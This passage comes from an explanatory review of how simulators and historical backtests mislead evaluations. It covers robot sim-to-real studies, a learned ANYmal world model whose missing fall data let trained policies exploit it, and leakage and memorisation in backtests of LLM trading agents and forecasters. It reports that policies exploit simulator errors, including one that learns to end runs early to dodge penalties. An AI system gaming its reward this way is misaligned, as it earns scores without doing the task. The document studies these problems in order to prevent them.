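They explicitly exclude the case where a developer trains a policy in a simulator and then deploys it. A robot that learns to walk in 4,096 copies of a physics engine does not need copies of the real world afterward. Their argument applies to policies that keep learning after release, and to anyone who assumes live training will be as fast as simulated training.

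### Using simulation to learn how to explore

Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, propose a compromise. Solving a task may take very precise movements, which a flawed simulator gets wrong. Collecting useful data about the task takes much less precision. A robot that has to push a puck to a target needs an accurate model of friction, but a robot that only has to hit the puck in various directions does not. They divide the work accordingly:

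1. In the simulator, train a set of exploratory policies that between them reach many different situations.
2. Run these policies on the real system, with some random actions mixed in, and record the results.
3. Learn the policy for the task itself from the real data.

In a puck-pushing test on a real robot arm, this approach succeeded in all six trials, while a policy transferred directly from the simulator failed in all six. The difference is too large to be luck, but it comes from a single task.

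They also prove that the gain can be exponential. If the simulator's one-step errors are at most ε, direct transfer can get stuck at a loss of about ε. Learning without a simulator, by adding random variation to the current best policy, can take exponentially many attempts. For example, if a task requires one exact sequence of 20 choices between two actions, random choices produce it about once in a million attempts. With good exploratory policies from the simulator, the number of real attempts needed grows only polynomially.

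The proof assumes that a limited set of features describes the transitions in both systems, and that some policy in the simulator can reach every part of that feature space. For example, a robot could not learn to explore a room that the simulator left out. The proof also assumes that the learner's models can represent the values it has to estimate.

This division of labour removes much of the incentive to exploit the simulator, because the developer no longer uses simulated scores to choose which policy to deploy. The delivery robot would learn in simulation how to drive to the door and how to drive down the corridor, then try both in the building. It would find the door locked and lose 60 seconds on that delivery, but it would not make the same choice every day. With a car or a surgical robot, a single failed attempt may cause unacceptable harm.

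### Changes that live data do not reveal

Daily retraining on live data did not measurably improve Fugu's performance on Puffer, although retraining on recent results should protect a policy against drift. Yan and colleagues retrained Fugu every day on the previous two weeks of data and compared it with copies they had trained once and left unchanged for up to 11 months. They suggest that Puffer's viewers may not have changed much, and they do not rule out that an old copy could fail suddenly.

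Parikh and colleagues identify a more basic problem: a policy's own data cover only the actions it takes. The store that sells out is an example. They call a drift hidden when the best action in some situation has become one the policy never takes there. A hidden drift is visible if the policy's own data are still enough to work out the new best action, and invisible otherwise.

Suppose a shop always orders 10 sandwiches. Customers want 6 on quiet days and 15 on busy days, so the shop sells either 6 or 10. Its average sales then rise from 7 a day to 9. If the shop knows these are the only two kinds of day, it can calculate that the share of busy days has risen from 25% to 75%. It can also calculate that an order of 15 would now sell 12.75 on average, even if it has never placed one. If the larger order is now the most profitable, this is a hidden drift that the shop can detect from its own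 sales.

Suppose there is also a third kind of day, when customers want exactly 10 sandwiches. The shop sells 10 on both these days and busy days, so it cannot tell them apart from its sales records. The rise from 7 to 9 could mean many more busy days, in which case the shop should order 15, or many more of the new kind, in which case extra sandwiches would go to waste. Another year of sales at the same order size would not show which change had happened.

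In the example that Parikh and colleagues use to prove that the loss can grow with the square of time, the untried action starts out worse than the usual one by Δ₀ and improves by D in every period in which the policy takes the usual one. The two are equal after T₀ = Δ₀/D periods. Over periods 0 to T, the loss relative to the best fixed plan is at least

D × ((T + 1 − T₀)/2)² − D/4

If the larger order starts £10 a day behind and gains £1 a day, it catches up after 10 days. Over 110 days the loss is about £2,500, and over 210 days it is about £10,000, however often the shop refits its simulator. The loss grows with the square of the time since the larger order caught up, because the daily advantage of switching and the number of days on which the shop misses it both increase. If demand stops drifting and settles at a new level, the shop loses the same amount each day.

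### Four ways to collect data

An operator can detect an invisible drift only by trying something the current policy does not recommend. Parikh and colleagues compare four strategies that differ in how much expected loss the operator allows from such attempts.

| Strategy | Refits the simulator | Tries other actions | Loss allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updating | No | No | None |
| Passive updating | Yes | No | None |
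| Exploration | Yes | Anywhere, at any time | Unlimited |
| Experiment | Yes | At random, on a sample, for a set period | Fixed in advance |

If nothing has changed since the developer built an accurate simulator, no strategy can beat the original one, and trying a worse action only loses money. Some of this loss is provably unavoidable for a developer who wants to detect changes. Suppose that a trial order costs the shop at least £20 when demand has not changed, and that the shop wants an 80% chance of detecting a real change with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Its expected loss when nothing has changed is then at least 20 × (0.80 − 0.05), or £15. Without any trial orders, the shop's records would look the same whether or not demand had changed, so no analysis of them could do better than guessing.

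Parikh and colleagues simulated a fleet of vending machines in nine zones to see which strategy earns the most. Each day, every machine receives one of six order quantities. Demand then shifts in either two zones or all nine. The fastest shifts are half complete in two days, and the slowest in about 230. In some versions, unsold stock keeps for four more days, so a mistake costs little, while in others it keeps for only one more day and costs more to dispose of.

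- When mistakes were cheap, no strategy beat the original policy by more than a few per cent.
- When mistakes were expensive and demand shifted at only a few machines, passive updating earned most where the shift was hidden. Its advantage shrank as more of the shift showed up in the policy's own data.
- When mistakes were expensive and demand shifted at many machines, bounded experiments usually earned most. An exploration method called Thompson sampling did better when the shift was slowest. It adds random variation to its estimates, with more variation for actions it has rarely tried, and then takes the action that looks best.

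Passive updating succeeds on hidden shifts in this study because the version tested, like the first shop, uses the sales it can see to estimate the mix of low, medium and high demand, then works out the value of larger orders from that estimate. Whether the operator can detect a drift therefore depends partly on how much they know about the structure of demand. If they are wrong about that structure, the estimate will be wrong too.

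Exploration can also cause bankruptcy, because nothing caps its losses. An experiment caps losses and leaves the machines outside the sample on the usual policy, so it is easier to justify when a mistake is expensive and nobody knows whether anything has changed. Developers who release a new policy in stages limit their losses in a similar way.

The vending machines were simulated, with the same demand types that the updating method assumes, so a different strategy could work better on real machines. The cap on an experiment's losses also relies on a simulator. Before each test, the operator uses the refitted simulator to estimate the test's cost. The larger the simulator's error about the actions being tested, the further the real cost can exceed that estimate. Often no machine has tried those actions recently, so the simulator is most likely to be out of date about them.

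## Does a more accurate simulator leave less to exploit?

Supporters of more faithful simulators expect the reality gap to shrink as the simulator improves. Those who favour varying the simulator or limiting optimisation against it doubt that accuracy is enough, because training can still exploit any remaining errors. They disagree partly because "accuracy" can mean predicting the next state in recorded data, estimating a particular policy's score, or identifying the better of two policies. Improving one can leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

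### Nine navigation models in a scanned room

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) measured how well a simulator ranks policies. They used Habitat, the indoor simulator that let robots slide along walls, and trained nine models to drive to a point given its distance and direction. The models differed in their sensors (a colour camera, a depth camera, or a colour camera with software that estimated depth), in whether the simulated robot slid on contact during training, and in how much random error its movements had.

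The researchers arranged cardboard boxes in a lab room in three layouts and made a 3D scan of each. Every model drove the same five routes in each layout, three times with a real wheeled robot and three times in the scanned copy. The 405 real runs took 40.5 hours.

For each model i, let s_i be its score in simulation and r_i its score on the robot, with averages s̄ and r̄ over the nine models. The sim-to-real correlation coefficient is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores:

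SRCC = Σ(s_i − s̄)(r_i − r̄) / √(Σ(s_i − s̄)² × Σ(r_i − r̄)²)

Suppose three models score 60, 70 and 80 in simulation. If they score 40, 50 and 60 on the robot, the correlation coefficient is 1, even though each simulated score is 20 points too high. If they score 50, 60 and 40 on the robot, the coefficient is −0.5, and the model with the best simulated score performs worst on the robot.

With the settings from a 2019 Habitat competition, the coefficient for success rate was only 0.18. All but one of the models succeeded nearly every time in simulation, but their success rates on the robot varied widely. The coefficient for path efficiency was 0.603. (Path efficiency is zero for a failed run, and otherwise the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route driven.)

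Sliding explained part of the mismatch. The real robot stopped when it hit an obstacle, while the simulated one slid along it and kept going. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line from start to finish, so when a robot slid around a corner, its measured path cut through the wall and was shorter than the distance it had moved.

Kadian and colleagues then kept the models fixed and tested them in simulation with sliding on or off and with 11 levels of movement noise. The best combination, no sliding and no noise, raised the coefficient to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for path efficiency. The number of model pairs whose path-efficiency ranking differed between simulation and reality fell from nine to five, out of 36.

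These are the path-efficiency scores, from best to worst on the robot:

| Sensor | Training | Simulated, sliding on | Simulated, sliding off | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | No sliding, full noise | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Estimated depth | No sliding, full noise | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Depth | Sliding, no noise | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Colour | Sliding, no noise | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Depth | No sliding, half noise | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
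| Estimated depth | Sliding, no noise | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Estimated depth | No sliding, half noise | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Colour | No sliding, full noise | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Colour | No sliding, half noise | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Correcting one physically wrong rule made the simulator much better at predicting the robot's performance, which is good evidence for repairing simulators. It is weaker evidence for realism in general, because adding noise to the test made the simulator less predictive, even though real robots do move imprecisely. Kadian and colleagues suspect that their noise model did not match the robot.

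The improved figures are probably a little too high, because the researchers chose the best of 22 combinations of settings using the same nine models that they then reported. The optimiser's curse therefore applies to the simulator's settings too. The low starting figure for success may have a second cause. When almost every model scores close to 100%, there is little variation to correlate, so any change that makes the simulated test harder could raise the figure.

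The three models that trained with sliding came third, fourth and sixth out of nine, so the table also doesn't show that this training ruined them, although Kadian and colleagues write that policies which exploit sliding "fail disastrously" in reality. With sliding on, the gap between simulation and reality was 0.06 for the depth model that trained with sliding, and 0.05 and 0.07 for the other two depth models. The gap was clearly larger after training with sliding only among the models that estimated depth. Much of the error therefore came from shift, which also inflated the scores of policies that had never trained with sliding.

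### Matching the test conditions

A simulated test can become more predictive of real performance without better physics. *What Do We Learn from a Large-Scale Study of Pre-Trained Visual Representations* (Silwal, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) compared five vision networks trained on large collections of images and video. Each network turned camera images into features, and a small policy learned from demonstrations how to act on those features. The real-robot tasks were pushing a cube, reaching a position, picking up a bottle and opening a drawer.

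The real results had a correlation of −0.475 with scores on CortexBench, an existing suite of simulated tasks. When the researchers built simulated copies of their own four tasks, the correlation rose to 0.895 (0.929 in the paper's introduction). The copies had similar objects and camera positions and used the same number of demonstrations as the real tasks, but the researchers did not fit the simulated physics to measurements. They also tested the last saved version of each policy instead of the best one, since finding the best version on a real robot would take too many trials.

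The 0.895 correlation comes from 20 points, one for each combination of network and task, so it partly reflects that reaching is easier than pushing a cube in both settings. A developer choosing a network needs to know whether the simulator ranks the networks correctly. Averaging the four tasks for each network leaves five points, and their correlation is about 0.63.

The policies in the real tests had learned from real demonstrations. When Silwal and colleagues instead put policies trained in the simulator on the robots, success at reaching fell from between 80% and 97% to zero with all five vision networks. The simulator was accurate enough to help compare vision networks, but not to train a policy for a real arm. The exception was navigation towards a photographed goal, where the policies trained on far more simulated experience. The policy that did best in reality succeeded in 60% of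 simulated runs and nine of ten real ones.

### When less physics transferred better

A more detailed simulator usually runs more slowly. In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) trained policies to steer walking robots through buildings, using simulators with two levels of detail. Once a second, a policy took in a depth image and set how fast the robot should move and turn. The detailed simulator converted those speeds into leg torques and computed forces and contacts 240 times a second. The simple one moved the robot directly to where those speeds would take it, or left it in place if something was in the way.

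The real robot was Spot, made by Boston Dynamics, whose own software controlled the legs. Each kind of policy had 15 real runs.

| Training simulator | Simulated success | Real success |
|---|---|---|
| Simple (Habitat) | 93% | 100% |
| Detailed (Habitat) | 60% | 40% |
| Detailed (iGibson) | 20% | 67% |

(The paper prints 67.7% for the last figure, but ten successes in 15 runs would be 66.7%.)

The policies had very different amounts of practice, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of fidelity. In Truong and colleagues' speed comparison, the simple simulator supplied 500 million steps of experience in three days, while the detailed one supplied 50 million in seven. They consider this fair because developers have limited time, but it remains unclear whether detailed physics would have produced a better policy given equal practice.

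The results also don't look like exploitation. The policies from the detailed simulators had mediocre scores even in simulation, and the one from iGibson did better on the robot than in simulation. A test between simulators is better evidence that policies learned to rely on something false in the detailed physics. For a smaller robot, a policy trained in Habitat's detailed version succeeded in 49.8% of runs there but only 22.3% in iGibson's detailed version, although both programs use the same physics engine.

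The simple simulator was also quite accurate about what the policy controlled. Spot's software moves the robot at roughly the speed the policy requests, so the policy does not need to know what the legs are doing. When the researchers measured the remaining errors in 6,000 real movements and added those errors to training, path efficiency on the robot rose from about 83% to 88%. They say that tasks like learning to walk or handling objects with fingers still need detailed physics.

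In *Learning to navigate efficiently and precisely in real environments*, Bono, Poirier and colleagues (2024) showed that leaving a robot's dynamics out of the simulator can make a policy fail. Their wheeled robot kept moving at up to one metre per second while its policy chose the next action, so how quickly it could speed up or brake mattered. They fitted an eight-parameter model of these dynamics to recordings of the robot. A policy trained without the model succeeded in 98% of 2,500 simulated runs under its own training conditions, but its success rate fell to 0.8% when the simulator included the model.

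On the real robot, policies succeeded in 40% of 20 runs after training with the motion model and 20% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The better policy had scored 100% in a simulated version of the same runs, so although the more accurate motion model probably helped, a large gap remained between simulation and reality. Like Truong's, this model did not compute forces or masses, so the two results are compatible. Both teams modelled how the robot responds to a command in as much detail as the policy's decisions required.

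### The missing falls

The gap between prediction accuracy and useful training can be much wider in a learned simulator. Singh, an independent researcher, audited the Robotic World Model, a learned simulator that Li and colleagues built for the four-legged robot ANYmal. Singh rebuilt its network, checked that the outputs matched exactly, and trained new copies on the only data released with it, ten 20-second recordings of simulated walking. In place of the live system, Singh used a hand-built model of the robot in the physics engine MuJoCo. A good policy could walk in this model, since the one Li and colleagues released fell in only one of 80 episodes.

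Singh then trained one policy in the released simulator and one in each of three rebuilt ones.

| Training simulator | Return in the learned simulator | Episodes with a fall in the physics engine |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 2.07 | 10% |
| Rebuilt, first | 5.13 | 100% |
| Rebuilt, second | 3.95 | 100% |
| Rebuilt, third | 3.79 | 100% |

Anyone choosing by simulated return would have picked one of the three policies that always fell. The rebuilt simulators were accurate on held-out recordings, but those recordings contained no falls in 10,000 time steps, so the part of the network that predicts when an episode ends in a fall had no examples to learn from. At most 0.2% of runs in the rebuilt simulators ended in a fall, although the same policies fell every time in the physics engine.

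Even when Singh gave the rebuilt simulators the true history of a robot about to fall, they predicted the fall within the next 0.2 seconds in at most 12% of cases. During training, the policies from these simulators had moved into states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded data as those of the released walking policy, compared with 1.9 times for the policy from the released simulator.

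This is a clear case of exploitation, and the reason is similar to the one in the delivery robot's locked-door example. A policy could lean, stumble or lunge and still collect reward because the simulator had no data on what happens after those movements. More recordings of successful walking would have improved average accuracy without correcting this error. Adding recordings of falls might correct it, but they would have to include the kinds of falls that a half-trained policy tends to have.

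The rebuilt simulators in this comparison also had no uncertainty penalty. Singh tried adding one, using five output networks trained on the same recordings. One policy then stood still and another fell in every episode, so the penalty did not make up for the missing data.

### Better predictions, worse policies

Developers often check a learned simulator by how well it predicts the next step, but this doesn't measure how errors compound over a long run. Singh found that the check can mislead developers even about prediction. Copies of a simulator trained to predict a single step had 14% less error at one step than copies trained on eight of their own steps, but 2.6 times as much error at 100 steps.

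Longer predictions are a better check, but they still did not identify simulators that would teach a policy to walk. Singh made 18 copies of the released simulator and trained each a little further on data from the MuJoCo model where the policies would later be tested. Every copy predicted MuJoCo's physics better than the original did at one and eight steps, but policies trained in 13 of the 18 failed.

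A simulator counts as failing here if most of its policies scored below 0.15 on a walking scale. A robot that stands still scores 0.07, the released policy scores 0.94, and policies newly trained in the released simulator scored about 0.6. At the original learning rate, 20 training steps were enough to cause failure in every run. A developer who chose the three simulators with the lowest error at eight steps would have got failing policies from all three.

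A simulator is trained to predict recorded data but used to produce a good policy, and the simulator that predicts best may not produce the best policy. Lambert and colleagues called this problem objective mismatch in 2020.

The walk test did better. The developer takes a policy already known to work, runs it in the learned simulator and sees whether it still walks. The released policy never fell in the released simulator, but it fell in 39% of runs in one that Singh trained from scratch, although that simulator predicted the physics more accurately than the released one at 1, 8 and 100 steps.

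Across the 18 copies and the original, two measures from the walk test had rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.79 with how well the newly trained policies walked. One was how closely the trusted policy followed its commanded speed, and the other was how much the simulator's five networks disagreed while it walked. Eight-step error ranked the simulators partly in reverse. However, all the copies came from the simulator in which the trusted policy already worked, so the test may only measure how much each copy differed from the original. The test also requires a working policy, which a team building its first simulator may not have.

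Singh does not know why better predictions came with worse policies. The further training may have damaged the simulator's behaviour in states the recorded data do not cover, and a policy could exploit that damage. Alternatively, the penalty may be responsible. In most of the copies, the five output networks disagreed more than in the original, which would have increased the penalty for walking during training.

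The second explanation has some support from a simulator that Singh trained from scratch on six million steps of data. Over 2,000 updates, the average run inside it shrank from 228 steps to one, because the policy learned to end each run before it collected more penalties. A policy that learns this will fall in the physics engine too, so the falls alone do not show whether it exploited an error or merely avoided the penalty. (Singh also attributes part of this simulator's poor quality to mistakes in how its data were scaled and to too little training.)

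The size of the penalty was also a problem. In the released simulator, disagreement between the networks had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the prediction error at 100 steps. But only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated estimate. To cover 68%, the predicted standard deviation would have to be 6.6 times as large at one step and 31 times as large at 100 steps.

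The five networks share 89% of their parameters, and after each step they all continue from their average prediction, so their predictions can't diverge much. When Singh let each network continue from its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps rose to 33%.

The audit is a preprint by one author, and no independent group has reproduced it. It covers one robot with one gait on flat ground, entirely in simulation. The policies were trained only briefly. The two policies from the released simulator that the 18 copies were compared against still fell in 31% and 35% of episodes.

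Singh had also committed in advance to a set of main tests, which were inconclusive. For example, the rank correlation between accuracy at 100 steps and walking was 0.16, with a 95% interval from −0.34 to 0.65. The walk test succeeded only in secondary analyses. It is more certain that accurate short-range prediction does not guarantee a walking policy, because there were 13 counterexamples. How often this happens with other learned simulators is unknown.

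### Which errors need fixing

An average error weights each event by how often it appears in the recorded data. If the data contain no falls, a simulator can get every fall wrong and still have a perfect score. Training will still reach such events if they earn high reward in the simulator, so limiting exploitation depends on accurately simulating the consequences, such as falling over or stopping at a wall, of highly rewarded actions. Extra detail about leg forces does little for a policy that only chooses a walking speed, and may deprive it of most of its practice.

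This supports a narrower version of the fidelity argument, in which developers work in rounds and fix the simulator errors that policies actually exploit. It also partly supports the opposing view, because each round of training may produce policies that exploit new errors.

None of these studies varied accuracy while keeping everything else equal. An experiment to decide the dispute could go as follows:

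1. Build four learned simulators of the same robot: a basic one, one with much more data on ordinary movement, one with added data on falls and collisions, and one with both.
2. Train several policies in each, using the same algorithm and number of steps, and save each policy at several stages.
3. Run the saved policies, along with a fixed reference policy that already works, in their own simulator and on the real robot.
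4. Subtract the reference policy's gap from each trained policy's gap to measure exploitation.

If more data on ordinary movement is enough to reduce exploitation, then improving a simulator's general accuracy does leave less to exploit. If only the data on falls and collisions reduces it, developers should focus on simulating failures accurately. If exploitation keeps growing with further training in all four simulators, developers will have to limit optimisation however accurate the simulator is. Because falls damage robots, a first trial could use a physics engine in place of the robot, but the final comparison would need real hardware.

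## How much of a score on recorded history is skill?

Singh's learned simulators went wrong because the recordings contained no falls. Trading agents and forecasters usually face a different problem because their simulator is recorded history. Its prices and headlines are real, but it covers only one course of events. The developer already knows how those events ended, and the model's training data may include the outcome.

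A backtest return has four parts:

backtest return = market drift + leaked information + luck + skill

Market drift is what the agent earned by holding assets that were rising anyway. Luck includes the selection bias from keeping the best of many scores. Leaked information and luck add nothing to the expected live return, and market drift helps only if the market keeps rising.

Suppose an agent gains 18% in a year when the market rises 14%. Its market exposure, written β, is 1.2, so its portfolio tends to move 1.2% for every 1% the market moves. If the risk-free rate is zero, exposure explains 1.2 × 14 = 16.8 points of the gain. The remainder is called alpha:

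α = 18 − 1.2 × 14 = 1.2 points

An investor could have earned 16.8% without picking stocks, by borrowing an amount equal to a fifth of their capital and putting everything into an index fund. Crediting the agent with the full 4 points between its 18% return and the market's 14% would therefore have overstated its skill. The same exposure would lose 16.8% if the market fell 14% next year.

Alpha still mixes skill with leaks and luck, and luck alone can easily exceed 1.2 points. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) ran 91 backtests of language-model agents, each about a year long, and the standard error of alpha was typically 7.2 points a year. With that much noise, it would take about 144 years of returns for a true alpha of 1.2 points a year to reach twice its standard error.

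### The Quantopian strategies

Backtests were poor guides to later returns even before language models began trading. *All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) studied 888 trading strategies that users of the website Quantopian had written and backtested. Each strategy had at least six months of market data from after its development. A strategy's Sharpe ratio in the backtest (its average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the volatility of its returns) explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance.

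The more often a user had backtested a strategy, the further its later results fell short of the backtest. Choosing the version that happened to score best would produce this pattern, but users who test heavily may also write different kinds of strategies.

### What the model remembers

A language model may have read about the period a backtest covers. Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna no data and asked how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves. For windows after its training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, and the 95% interval included zero.

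In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested whether returns fall in periods this memory doesn't cover. They used GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, to run five published trading agents on NASDAQ-100 stocks. The market rose 13.8% in the earlier test period (April to September 2021) and 13.4% in the later one (July to December 2024). In the later period, the agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower and their total returns 50% to 72% lower.

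The overall market return cannot explain the fall, since it was almost the same in both periods. However, *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang et al., 2026) points out that a later period changes market conditions as well as what the model remembers, so a decline alone does not prove memorisation. For example, two periods with the same market return can differ in how many stocks shared the gains. A useful control would be a model whose training data ended before 2021. If its scores fell just as much, a harder market in 2024 would explain the fall.

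Li and colleagues also altered the agents' inputs, for example by deleting earnings reports or replacing prices with random series. Between 69% and 82% of predictions stayed the same, so the data evidently had little effect on them. The agents may have relied on memory, or they may have tended to recommend famous technology companies regardless of the data.

Hiding names and dates is a cleaner test because the market period stays the same. In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) introduced KTD-FIN, a benchmark of Chinese stocks released in May 2026 that replaces every company code and date with an alias, both in the prompts and in the results of the agent's tools. The agents saw only prices and figures calculated from them. Ten language models then tried to identify the stocks and dates. The most successful one included the right stock among its five guesses 10.2% of the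 time, and none identified both the stock and the approximate date in more than 1.5% of cases.

With company names visible, one model's explanation for buying a company described it as a "liquor leader", which the model could not have learned from prices. With names hidden, its explanations covered only price trends and volatility. But its median return over ten short periods barely changed, at −2.11% with names and −1.83% without them. Memory clearly affected the model's explanations, but there is no sign that it raised the score. The researchers ran the full comparison on only this model, and others may have memorized more that is useful for trading.

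### What remains after market exposure

Zhu and colleagues then split the returns of ten masked agents from January 2024 to April 2026. For each day, they estimated how much of every stock's return was common to all stocks and how much came from nine styles, such as recent price momentum or high volatility. What remained was specific to the stock. They weighted these parts by the agent's holdings and added them up over the period. These are the results for four of the agents, in percentage points:

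| Agent | Common to all stocks | Styles | Stock selection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +41.8 | +29.2 | −0.7 | +70.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +35.0 | +16.6 | +0.2 | +51.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | +40.0 | +11.8 | −14.9 | +36.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +32.1 | +22.0 | −77.8 | −23.7 |

Claude Opus 4.7 was the only one of the ten agents whose stock selection added to its return, and the gain was practically zero, at 0.2 points over more than two years. A leaderboard of total returns would have ranked Qwen3.6-Plus well ahead of Claude, mainly because of the styles of stock Qwen held.

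Wang reached a similar result with US stocks in November 2026. Six models from four companies traded 56 large stocks in three periods: the rising market of 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020. After accounting for each run's exposure to the overall market, company size, growth stocks and momentum, Wang found no statistically significant alpha in any of the 91 runs. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%.

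In the median run, exposures accounted for 78% of the return. This figure uses the absolute sizes of the parts of the return, because a gain from one exposure can offset a loss from another. All six models beat the market on average in 2022, but mainly because they kept much of their money in cash.

Since a year's alpha is so noisy, Wang also checked the agents' 9,101 individual trades. For each trade, Wang swapped the stock for a random one from the same sector on the same day, and repeated this 1,000 times. An agent with no skill would rank at the 50th percentile on average, and these agents ranked at the 54th. The stocks they sold beat the market by 0.32% over the next five days.

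Most of Wang's models were small or mid-size, so the strongest models might do better, and the results do not rule out a small amount of skill. But none of the six models showed significant alpha in the two older periods, even though all had training cutoffs after 2022 and any memory of those periods should have helped them.

### Leaks in the news and the stock list

A backtest can leak future information even if the model has memorized nothing. Many backtests match news to prices by calendar date, so they pair a 4:05 p.m. headline with that day's 4:00 p.m. closing price. Wang tested a simple rule that holds a stock for one day after good company news and bets against it after bad news. When the backtest matched news by date and traded at closing prices, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. When it used publication times and traded at the next opening price, the rule lost 0.067%. Most of the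 difference came from 178 headlines published after the market closed.

The language-model agents did not benefit from the same evening headlines when their orders still went through at the next opening price, because that price already reflected the news. A leaked headline is worth much more if the simulator also lets the agent trade at the price from before the news.

The choice of stocks can also leak information about the future. Wang's 56 stocks are companies that are large today. In 2020, an equal investment in each would have gained 40.1%, compared with 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Nobody in January 2020 could have known which companies to put on that list. Hiding the companies' names does not remove this advantage, but comparing each trade with random stocks from the same list does, because the random choices benefit equally.

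Xu and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of language-model trading for six such threats. No study fully documented when its information became available, what its models might remember, how it chose its stocks, its trading costs, or how it selected its final configuration. Four studies report separate results for different market periods according to the review's text, but six do according to its table. None of the 18 studies corrected for the number of strategies tried.

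One of them, FinMem, chose the risk setting that gave the highest return in the test period. Another, FinCon, included only stocks with more than 800 news articles across its training and test periods, so coverage that appeared during the test helped decide which stocks the agent could trade. Xu and colleagues chose their sample of studies by hand and judged what the studies reported, not whether the results were wrong. Their review therefore shows that the evidence is incomplete, but it can't be used to estimate how much the returns are inflated.

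### Forecasting questions that reveal their answers

Forecasting avoids some of these difficulties because each question has a definite outcome. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. Forecasting 50% every time scores 0.25.

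The choice of questions can reveal answers even without any documents. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, call this logical leakage. In their example, a time traveller from 2035 asks whether humans will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because otherwise the traveller could not yet know it. A backtest leaks answers in the same way if it includes only questions that already have an answer. "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" can enter a 2024 test set only if the war has already begun.

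Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier benchmark, and at least 10% in another, revealed their answers in this way. They recommend using only questions for which every possible outcome could be confirmed by the test date. The Sudan question would not qualify, because nobody can confirm a "no" until 2036.

Web search can also leak later information, even when results are filtered by date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 393 questions with known answers, setting Google to return only pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after that date, and for 41%, at least one page directly revealed the answer. Some pages had changed since publication, such as a 2016 article about North Korea with a sidebar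 describing a missile launch in December 2023.

To measure the effect, they picked 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025 for which the search had found a page that revealed the answer. They then gave the same model different sets of pages:

| Pages given to the model | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.244 |
| Pages without later information | 0.242 |
| Pages with major or direct leaks | 0.108 |

The clean pages hardly helped, so almost all the apparent benefit of search came from leaks. The 0.108 is probably better than an ordinary leaky backtest would produce, because the model saw only the leaked pages rather than having to find them among dozens of others. The same model also judged which pages leaked, so it may have made the same mistakes in both roles.

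### Freezing the sources

*HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) replaced live search with a fixed archive of about 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments, stored as monthly copies that later edits cannot change. Each question comes from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, and has its own cutoff date. Whenever an agent searches or opens a thread, the database returns only posts created before that cutoff, and the agent cannot override this rule.

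Access to the archive lowered the Brier score for eight of nine models, by up to 23% (from 0.234 to 0.179). The finding that clean pages hardly helped came from very different questions. Before testing, Ye and colleagues used an automated judge to look for posts supporting each market's actual outcome, and kept only markets with strong evidence.

A live forecaster cannot choose questions this way because it does not know the outcomes. The database hides later posts from the agent, but hindsight still affects which questions the agent gets. The improvement therefore shows how much search can help when useful evidence exists, and probably overstates how much it would help on ordinary questions.

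Search engines can also rank old pages using information from later years. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a filter for pages from before December 2018, and results about the city's virology institute featured prominently. Those pages could all be old, but the institute became internationally famous only after the pandemic began.

### Can a cleaned backtest replace live testing?

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FinForesight*, compared backtests directly with live forecasts. The backtests covered events after the models' training cutoffs, while the agents made the live forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes. Three models each ranked US stocks by future return, predicted market reactions to events and forecast company finances. The average gap between backtest and live scores shrank as the researchers restricted search more tightly:

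| Restriction on search | Average gap |
|---|---|
| No check on dates | 0.120 |
| No pages from after the forecast date | 0.062 |
| The same, plus a language model that rejects later information | 0.029 |

A gap of 0.029 is small, since the live scores Liu and colleagues list for two of the tasks ranged from 0.58 to 0.86. But the comparison covers only matched one-week periods, and three models are too few to show whether a backtest ranks agents correctly. The language-model filter also rejected pages with unclear dates, some of which may have been legitimate evidence. Losing that evidence could lower the backtest score and hide any boost from leaked information that the filter missed.

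Supporters of cleaned backtests also argue that live tests give too little information. Each day in a live market happens only once, so an agent released next year cannot compete on this year's days. A backtest can repeat the same days as often as needed. Repetition matters because pairs of Wang's runs with the same model but different random seeds ended 5.2 points apart on average, while only 8.7 points separated the best and worst models in 2026.

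Critics reply that each fix blocks only one way for later information to enter the test. A model may still remember what happened even if publication times are correct, and hiding names doesn't fix a stock list chosen with hindsight. Testing after the training cutoff leaves only a short period to test on, and the cutoff itself may be inexact. When Paleka and colleagues told GPT-4o that its knowledge ended in November 2023 instead of October, it gave the date of a presidential meeting that took place in mid-November, though it may have guessed the date from earlier reports.

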